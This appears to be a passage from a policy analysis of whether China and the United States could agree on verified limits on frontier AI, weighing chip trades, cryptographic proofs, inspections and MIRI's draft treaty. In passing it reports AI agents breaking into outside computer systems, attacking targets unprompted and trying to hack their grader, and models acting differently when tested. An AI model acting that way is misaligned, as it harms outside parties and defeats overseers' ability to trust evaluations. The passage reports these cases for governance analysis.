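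Many of their proposals involve only talks and sharing methods. In views that AI Safety in China collected around the May summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and suggested narrower steps, such as technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety. Sun wanted to turn the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons into more detailed rules for assessing and controlling risk.

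Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set clearer conditions. Cai supported mutual exchanges on incident reports and model evaluation, but said China would not accept "being folded passively into" review or compliance frameworks that the United States had defined alone. This objection is to one-sided checks, so a reciprocal arrangement might satisfy it. Cai also warned against using AI security to justify treating civilian AI, open-source models and cloud services as security matters. That condition is harder to reconcile with inspections, because inspectors would have to examine commercial data centres to verify a limit on large training runs.

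*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) makes the strongest Chinese case for verification in these sources. Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua, argues that rivals don't need to trust each other first, because Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and on-site inspections. Dong proposes that third parties test a model for dangerous abilities before release. After release, records that are hard to falsify would show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, while cryptography would protect the model's weights.

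In Dong's view, China and the United States each want proof from the other. Beijing sees tests built around American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests, while Washington finds little reassurance in a Chinese safety pledge without outside verification. Dong therefore wants scientists from both countries and elsewhere to decide together which abilities to test and what evidence to require.

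But Dong also says that the inspection record of arms control offers "only limited guidance" for AI, because models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test. A stored chemical such as thiodiglycol does not change in response to an inspection. Dong concludes that verification must be "continuous, independent and jointly designed". Such verification would be much more intrusive than routine chemical inspections.

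In November 2025 the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, released a report proposing a global framework, centred on the United Nations, for managing the risks of the most advanced AI. According to AI Safety in China, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the report, which had about 40 contributors. Official sponsorship suggests that Beijing welcomes the discussion, but it does not commit Beijing to the proposals.

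A year later, 12 Chinese and Western researchers addressed verification directly in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They draw on lessons from past cooperation and ask how governments could turn broad goals, such as "AI will remain safe", into specific claims that someone can check, such as "this data centre contains no more than 20,000 chips". The Chinese authors include Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, and the Western authors include Ó hÉigeartaigh.

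They discuss three complementary approaches to verification. Broadly, oversight-based verification depends on people such as auditors and inspectors, proof-based verification on mathematical or cryptographic evidence, and infrastructure-based verification on the chips and data centres themselves. Oversight is closest to what the OPCW does. The other two would rely on technical methods like those engineers are now testing for data centres.

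Shih and colleagues are cautious about how soon this could happen. They say the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry. They also discuss how to develop verification tools that both sides trust. Their paper is good evidence that Chinese scholars can work openly on the problem with foreigners, since those at major Chinese institutions would be unlikely to publish such work if officials had put the subject off limits. The paper does not show that any Chinese agency has agreed to take part in a trial.

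### The checks Chinese companies already face

Chinese AI companies are used to inspection by their own state. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to file information about those algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In August 2023, the government extended the filing rule to generative AI services that are offered to the public and could influence public opinion, and required their providers to carry out a security assessment.

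In a 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee told developers to assess a model by drawing at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and having people judge its answers, at least 90% of which must be acceptable. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were also testing models themselves and reviewing training data. Chinese companies therefore already show their government some of what a foreign inspector might ask to see.

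These checks have a different purpose from AI inspections under a treaty. They deal largely with what a chatbot tells the public, including whether its answers are politically acceptable. The 2023 rules do not cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China, so a company could do a very large training run for internal use without triggering this assessment, even though an international agreement might restrict such a run.

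Domestic checks also keep secrets within the country. When Alibaba shows training data to a Chinese regulator, it may worry about leaks to competitors, but the Chinese state does not lose information to a rival. Compliance with these rules is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would treat foreign inspectors. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short briefing, describes audits and self-reporting in China, the European Union and the United States, and notes that self-reporting does not replace external verification.

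Chinese regulators could still do part of the work by collecting declarations from companies and accompanying foreign inspectors, as Chinese officials do for chemicals. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests civilian nuclear power as a model, because International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors work alongside two Chinese agencies there. It also warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence or power to enforce even national law consistently. The nuclear inspections also cover only civilian facilities that China has chosen to offer.

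It is unclear which Chinese agency would coordinate inspections of advanced AI. According to the Asia Society, the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services, the armed forces and China's network of AI safety institutes all have a stake, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. By contrast, China has a standing system for coordinating chemical inspections. It could build something similar for AI, but the security services and the armed forces would probably have more say in it.

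If the United States and China each policed their own companies, each would still need to know that the other was doing so honestly. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, leaves open how the two countries would check each other's domestic enforcement. It adds that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may get in the way before technical ones do.

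### Early openness or a preference for weak institutions

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements that could support an optimistic reading of this record as the start of a process that might lead to inspections. Its publisher, MIRI, is an American research institute that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. The paper quotes Xi's call in July 2026 for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", and China's UN ambassador, who in 2023 wanted evaluation across the whole life cycle of AI and the ability to "press the stop button". These statements show that senior officials take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, at least in public, but the officials don't say in any of them that foreigners should do the monitoring.

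The Geneva Centre for Security Policy argues in *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* that states almost always start with narrow steps, such as incident reporting, rather than a comprehensive regime for a new technology. Civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all developed this way. On this view, the incident channel could eventually lead to shared tests and then to inspections.

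Arms control gives less support to this argument. The chemical weapons treaty provided for inspections from the day it took effect, while the biological weapons treaty, in force since 1975, still has none. In aviation, each country gains when another's aircraft are safer, but military rivals have less reason to share what they know, so a reporting channel between them could never lead to inspections.

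The alternative reading is that China prefers institutions that give it influence without letting outsiders inspect it. WAICO fits this reading well, as do a white paper that doesn't mention verifying limits on AI and a dialogue for exchanging views. But much of this record would look the same if China were willing to accept inspections. It would still have been unlikely to include them in an organisation without the United States, or to offer them to Washington before being asked.

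The white paper is somewhat better evidence, and it slightly favours the view that China prefers weak institutions. China could have endorsed verification of AI agreements in principle while giving up almost nothing, as it did in the negotiations on biological weapons, but it did not. China's response to a specific, reciprocal proposal would be much better evidence, but neither government is known to have made one.

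## Which conditions could be recreated for AI

Many of the conditions that made the chemical treaty easy for China to accept were in place before the negotiations ended. For AI, governments would have to create similar conditions through their choices about what an agreement restricts, what it offers in return and how inspectors work. Researchers and former officials have suggested ways to create nearly all of them. These suggestions often conflict, because a term that appeals to Beijing may make cheating harder to detect or lose support in Washington.

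### Restricting only what neither army wants

The Chinese armed forces would give up little under an AI agreement that covered only things they have no use for. The usual candidates are models that could help terrorists make a pathogen and AI development that escapes human control, because no army gains from an epidemic started by terrorists or from software its operators can't control.

Even people who expect little from Beijing accept this common interest. McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China under President Biden, predicts in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China will use AI talks mainly to gain access to American technology, but agrees that a biological weapon developed with a model's help could be catastrophic for both countries. Around the start of September 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV asked for a similarly narrow agenda that would separate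 "a genuine security threat" from mere technological competition, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

Some of the AI threats that the US and China might address together involve capabilities their armies want. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) suggests starting with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures such as defective code that could damage critical infrastructure. Both armies could accept rules on defective code, but both also want AI for cyber operations.

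A narrow agreement would leave most of the competition unrestricted. Both countries could keep buying chips, training larger models and putting AI into drones and command systems. If Beijing mainly fears falling further behind the United States, as McGuire believes, the agreement would not address that fear, or American worries about the Chinese army's use of AI.

MacCarthy and Schonander want each side to describe how it tests and controls its models, without making its own restraint depend on the other's. This could work for models that could help someone make pathogens, because every government has its own reasons to keep them from terrorists. But other countries have little reason to inspect a government that has no motive to cheat, so such an agreement could succeed without showing whether China would admit inspectors.

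If one side did insist on inspections, they would be intrusive despite their narrow purpose. To learn whether a model can help design a pathogen, inspectors have to test the model itself, which comes much closer to a company's secrets than counting its chips does. People who download a published model can remove its safeguards, so an effective rule would probably also limit what Chinese companies may publish, at a commercial cost to them. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure on open models as a disguised attempt to hold back its AI industry.

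### Paying with chips, cloud services or markets

The closest AI equivalent to the chemical treaty's trade rules is the "Secure Chips Agreement" proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Members would promise not to use the most advanced AI chips for excessively risky training runs, and countries outside the agreement would lose access to those chips. The first step would be a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique identity.

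Chips work less well than chemicals as a reward for compliance. A factory uses up its thiodiglycol and has to buy more, so a supplier can punish cheating by stopping sales, but a chip keeps working for years after delivery. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that shared export controls are hard to make robust against a country that later decides to break the agreement.

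Delivering the chips in instalments would reduce this problem. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary on the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips suggested limiting the numbers and using each shipment as leverage, though its aim was to preserve the American advantage, not to obtain inspections. Suppose Washington promised 400,000 chips in 16 quarterly shipments of 25,000. If China expelled the inspectors after a year, it would keep 100,000 chips and lose the other 300,000. If Washington stopped deliveries after a year, the inspectors would have seen one year of Chinese data, and China would have received a quarter of the chips. Neither side would risk the whole bargain at once, but China would depend on a new American decision every three months.

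A withdrawal clause could make the offer a little more dependable. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a country give four months' notice before leaving an agreement to cap training runs, because the fastest construction of a very large AI data centre so far took about that long. The same rule for chip deliveries would guarantee China at least one more shipment. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of a sample of 86. Finke also expects damage to a country's reputation to be the main penalty for breaking the agreement, which may not reassure China, since it has seen American chip policy change several times in a year.

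AI training would be easier to verify if Chinese companies did it through cloud services in American-run data centres, because the operator would already know how many chips each customer used and no inspector would need to enter China. But Washington could cut off the service within hours, and Chinese companies would have to run their most valuable work on a rival's machines. Another possibility is to sell China chips that run models well but train them badly. Owners could probably adapt today's versions for training, so manufacturers would have to design new ones that prevented it.

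In the United States, opposition to any such trade extends well beyond those who want maximum pressure on China. McGuire would tighten export controls, but MacCarthy and Schonander, who want more cooperation, also rule out offering chips in exchange for restraint. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary recommends that Washington reject "chips for safety", as it did in 2024. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, a competitor of Chinese developers, wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials left export controls out of the system they proposed in September 2026. The policy is not settled, however. In December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between a transactional approach to China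 and stricter enforcement.

Opponents have a technical argument as well. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader has to notice and respond before the follower catches up. In Gan's main scenario, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. That source dries up as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes

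12 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 2.7 times as much monitoring.

These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute. Chips would give China a reason to accept inspections and Washington a reason to demand more of them.

Even if it were offered chips in return for accepting checks, Beijing may not want them. Nvidia's H200 is nearly six times as powerful as the chip the company could previously sell in China, according to the FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls. American rules issued in January 2026 required Chinese buyers to show "sufficient security procedures" and to promise not to use the chips for military purposes. By May, Chinese companies had not completed their purchases, on guidance from Beijing, according to a Reuters report cited in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*. This is the nearest thing to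 a trial of chips in return for checks. Reuters could not establish exactly why China had not taken up the offer, and a wish to protect domestic chipmakers would explain it just as well as dislike of the conditions.

Some Americans would use trade as a threat instead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to restrict trade to obtain a mutual one. The chemical treaty's embargo was also a threat, but it applied to every country that stayed out, including the United States, so China could join without appearing to give in to its main rival. A threat aimed only at China would lack that advantage.

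### Rights over American laboratories

China's claim on Japan gave it something it could not easily have obtained outside the treaty. For AI, the nearest substitute is a right to know what happens inside American laboratories. CCTV has made similar demands. It said the United States "must first prove that the rules are equally effective against its own companies", and asked whether those companies should undergo third-party audits.

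American companies have begun to admit some outside evaluators. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that each leading developer give a team of independent evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, to check safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this and had started by November. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require independent audits of the most advanced models, according to the Center for American Progress.

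An agreement could entitle China to the American evaluators' findings in exchange for similar findings about Chinese laboratories. Washington would accept this much more easily than Chinese inspectors in San Francisco, but it would be worth less to Beijing, which would want to know who chose the evaluators and who paid them. Washington would ask the same about evaluators working under the Chinese Communist Party. Both governments would put more trust in a mixed team employed by a joint body, but such a team would bring back the risk of spying that using domestic evaluators was meant to avoid.

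A smaller right, to question the other side's engineers after a serious incident, might be more realistic. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into outside computer systems. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets without being asked to and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The Center for American Progress recommends that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the case, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, and take questions. Governments could make such briefings obligatory after any serious incident. The OPCW already asks a government to explain an unclear inspection finding before it takes stronger action. The right would let China ask about incidents that it has reason to worry about and cannot investigate alone. China's own laboratories would also have to answer questions, but only after a serious incident.

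### Proofs before visits

Engineers can do more about secrecy than about the other conditions. The two countries could first develop technical proofs together and test them where no secrets are at risk, rather than starting with inspectors in Chinese data centres. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compared several fields of safety research by how far joint work would advance dangerous abilities, expose secrets or create openings for sabotage. They concluded that verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation.

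The Cold War offers precedents. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test site, which Bucknall and colleagues credit with helping later agreements. The Open Skies Treaty let members fly over each other's territory. In case the country being flown over distrusted the equipment, it could inspect the aircraft beforehand to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, or provide its own.

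A similar rule could cover monitoring devices in data centres. Suppose an American supplier delivers ten identical devices, and Chinese engineers install one at random and dismantle the other nine. If the supplier has hidden a spying tool in one device, the engineers have a 90% chance of dismantling that device. If all ten contain the tool, the engineers have nine chances to find it. The method works only if they can recognise the tool, which is easier with a simple device than with an advanced chip.

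The first trials could use models that Chinese companies have already published, so no weights would be at risk. Later trials could move to the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues proposed, and then to one commercial data centre without military customers in each country. On-site visits would come last, for cases that the proofs could not settle. Daley also wants joint testing before negotiating positions harden. The scientists who prepared the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban spent two decades on such work, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

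A country could take part in the trials and still refuse the visits, so China's participation would be only modest evidence that it would accept visits. Bucknall and colleagues add that either side could plant a backdoor in jointly built systems. A larger problem is that proofs from declared data centres do not reveal undeclared ones. For those, each country would still depend on its intelligence services and, in the end, on access to suspicious sites.

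### A shared fear of losing control

The fear that a technology might escape human control could matter for AI, but it played no part in the chemical talks. If Chinese and American leaders both had this fear about AI, each side would want limits on the other's laboratories badly enough to accept some on its own.

Xi has expressed this concern publicly, saying at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026 that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". The Center for American Progress finds the concern believable because the Communist Party's first aim is to stay in power, and an AI system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The Center adds that the party probably sees more danger in American laboratories than in Chinese ones, which it believes it controls.

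That last point makes the fear less useful for inspections, because a government that worries mainly about foreign laboratories has a reason to inspect them but hardly any reason to open its own. The phrase "human control" is also ambiguous. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab points out that Chinese writers define loss of control in many different ways, and a party that already supervises what chatbots say could mean its own political control.

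McGuire, by contrast, concludes from the first official AI dialogue in 2024 that Beijing cares more about catching up than about extreme risks. Washington sent technical experts to discuss those risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He adds that China has never experienced anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which was followed within nine months by a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

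The Cuban missile crisis is only a partly encouraging precedent for AI inspections. Fear of nuclear war led the United States and the Soviet Union to set up a hotline and to ban the nuclear tests that each could detect from a distance. It did not get them to agree on foreign inspectors, so the 1963 treaty left out underground tests.

Statements also require little sacrifice, so it would be stronger evidence of fear if Beijing stopped a leading Chinese company from releasing a model on safety grounds and accepted the lost business. Some experts interpreted Xi's July speech as a hint of restrictions on open models. The evidence so far suggests that Chinese leaders take the danger seriously enough to talk about it, but not that they fear it more than falling behind. It is also unclear whether American leaders share this fear. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten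 humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, and Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not.

### One bargain in four versions

To see how these conditions interact, suppose the United States and China agree to ban any training run above 10^26 operations unless the developer has declared it in advance and accepts monitoring. Daley analyses this kind of agreement but does not specify a threshold.

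A Chinese company that planned such a run would tell its government, which would notify a joint secretariat of the site, the number of chips, the starting date and the expected total. During the run, the data centre would send the secretariat records that are hard to falsify. The secretariat's staff would compare these with the chip inventories and request managed access to the site if the figures did not match. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on its consequences, such as extra inspections or a suspension of market access.

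Reports would have to be frequent. With the chips from the earlier example, each performing 10^15 operations per second at 40% of capacity, a cluster of 100,000 would do

100,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day,

and would pass the threshold in 29 days. A secretariat that received records once a month might discover an undeclared run only after the model existed. The bargain would also miss some progress entirely, because developers can improve a model's abilities by letting it compute for longer when it answers, without a new training run.

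The table scores the bargain from China's point of view, from −2 (a strong reason to refuse) to +2 (a strong reason to accept). The scores are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably move many of them by a point.

| Version | Military | Trade | Leverage | Secrecy | Shared fear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical treaty, for comparison | +1 | +1 | +2 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Basic AI bargain | −1 | 0 | +1 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
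| Narrower scope | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Chips in return | −1 | +1 | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| Proofs before visits | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The basic bargain gets −1 for its military effect because China could no longer surprise the United States with a very large training run, although it could still train whatever it liked. China would gain some leverage from being notified of American runs. The biggest drawback is the loss of secrecy, since the records could reveal much more than the size of a run.

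Under a narrower scope, monitors check only that developers have tested whether their largest models help with pathogens or try to evade control. This removes the military disadvantage and fits the shared fear better. But China would no longer learn when American runs happen, and the monitors would need access to the models, so the secrecy score does not improve. Offering chips in return scores only one point because Beijing has reason to doubt that the supply would last and wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. Requiring proofs before visits replaces most of the records with digital fingerprints and tests in a jointly run facility, which hides much of the detail but not the number and timing of the runs.

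Each change raises the total by one point, so the totals alone do not show which matters most. Adding the scores also makes sense only if a gain in one column can make up for a loss in another. China's record gives reason to doubt this, because China gave up military capability under the nuclear test ban but has kept foreign inspectors away from its main military secrets. If a −2 on secrecy is enough to make China refuse an agreement, neither chips nor a narrower scope would secure one. The change of inspection method would then matter most, because it is the only one that removes the −2.

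This conclusion depends on how sensitive the sites are. If both countries moved their largest training runs to data centres with no military customers, the basic bargain might score only −1 on secrecy. There would then be no veto to remove, and a chip offer that Beijing trusted could do more than better technology to win its acceptance. For Washington, offering chips would be the biggest concession, while proofs would leave it less certain that China was complying.

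### The much stricter MIRI draft

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a far more demanding proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would halt progress towards AI that is much better than people at every mental task, potentially for decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would rule out new runs as large as one a Chinese start-up had already completed.

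The lower thresholds change what inspectors have to find. The table shows how many of the example chips it would take to reach each threshold if they ran for 100 days at 40% of capacity.

| Threshold | Rule | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Declaration and monitoring in the worked bargain | About 29,000 |
| 10^24 operations | Ban in the MIRI draft | About 290 |
| 10^22 operations | Approval and monitoring in the MIRI draft | 3 |

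Inspectors are unlikely to miss a building with 29,000 chips, but they could easily miss three chips under a desk. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that governments locate existing AI chips, gather them in monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. Intelligence agencies, challenge inspections, interviews and whistleblowers would help find the rest. The draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification, so checks would cover scientists' work as well as machines.

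The draft offers China more than the modest bargain does in one respect. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead. On the same scale, China might score the draft −2 for military cost, 0 for trade, +2 for leverage, −2 for secrecy and +1 for shared fear. The total is −1, the same as for the modest bargain, but China would have two strong reasons to refuse, military cost and secrecy, instead of one. Only much greater fear of AI in both governments could outweigh them. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist, and suggest reaching the full agreement in stages.

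Long pauses may also become harder to sustain. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing while development stands still, so the time a follower would need to catch up by cheating falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. In Gan's example, cooperation lasts until month 19, after which the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than at least one side gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 32. Gan applies the model to Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a pause from 2035 that would last five years, almost twice as long as those 32 months. The MIRI draft's control over chips might slow the fall in catch-up time. But Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, not the secrets it exposes, so the model probably understates how hard it would be for China to agree.

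### If one side expects a decisive lead

Daley concedes that a country that expected AI to give it lasting dominance might refuse every version of the bargain. Advance notice of large training runs is attractive when neither side thinks a small lead will last, but a leader that expects to turn its lead into a monopoly gains nothing by warning its rival.

The objection now applies more to Washington than to Beijing. Finke puts the best American models about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and McGuire puts the gap at eight months. The country that is behind has the most to gain from warning. Beijing may also care less about a single decisive breakthrough. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI as a powerful tool rather than artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human ability in every area. This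 is an outside expert's interpretation, and Beijing's goal could change quickly if a rival seemed close to artificial general intelligence.

Expecting to win is not enough to make refusal sensible, because the leader also has to consider what happens if it is wrong. Suppose it values a lasting victory at 100, both defeat and a loss of control over AI at −100, and an agreement at 20. If w is the probability of victory, racing is worth

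100w − 100(1 − w) = 200w − 100,

which exceeds 20 only if w is above 60%. If there is no danger of losing control, the leader needs a 60% chance of beating its rival. If one race in five ends in loss of control, it has to win more than three quarters of the others. If two in five do, even certainty of beating the rival is not enough. The values are invented, but they show why the shared fear bears on this objection more than chips do. Payment raises the value of an agreement somewhat, whereas fear lowers the value of winning the race.

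McGuire would respond to the problem by using stricter export controls to widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months. On this argument, a frightened China would welcome even modest limits on American AI and would comply because it feared detection. But a two-year lead would also strengthen Washington's hope of a decisive victory, making it more tempted to refuse those limits. Inspections would also become more dangerous for China, because they would reveal its weaknesses to a much stronger rival.

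A country's position in the AI race could also change after it signed. Finke recommends a fixed first period, after which a new organisation would specify when it was safe to relax the limits. Finke also recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, which would make it easier for China to join while it was behind. But that right would also let China end the inspections with four months' notice if it later expected to win.
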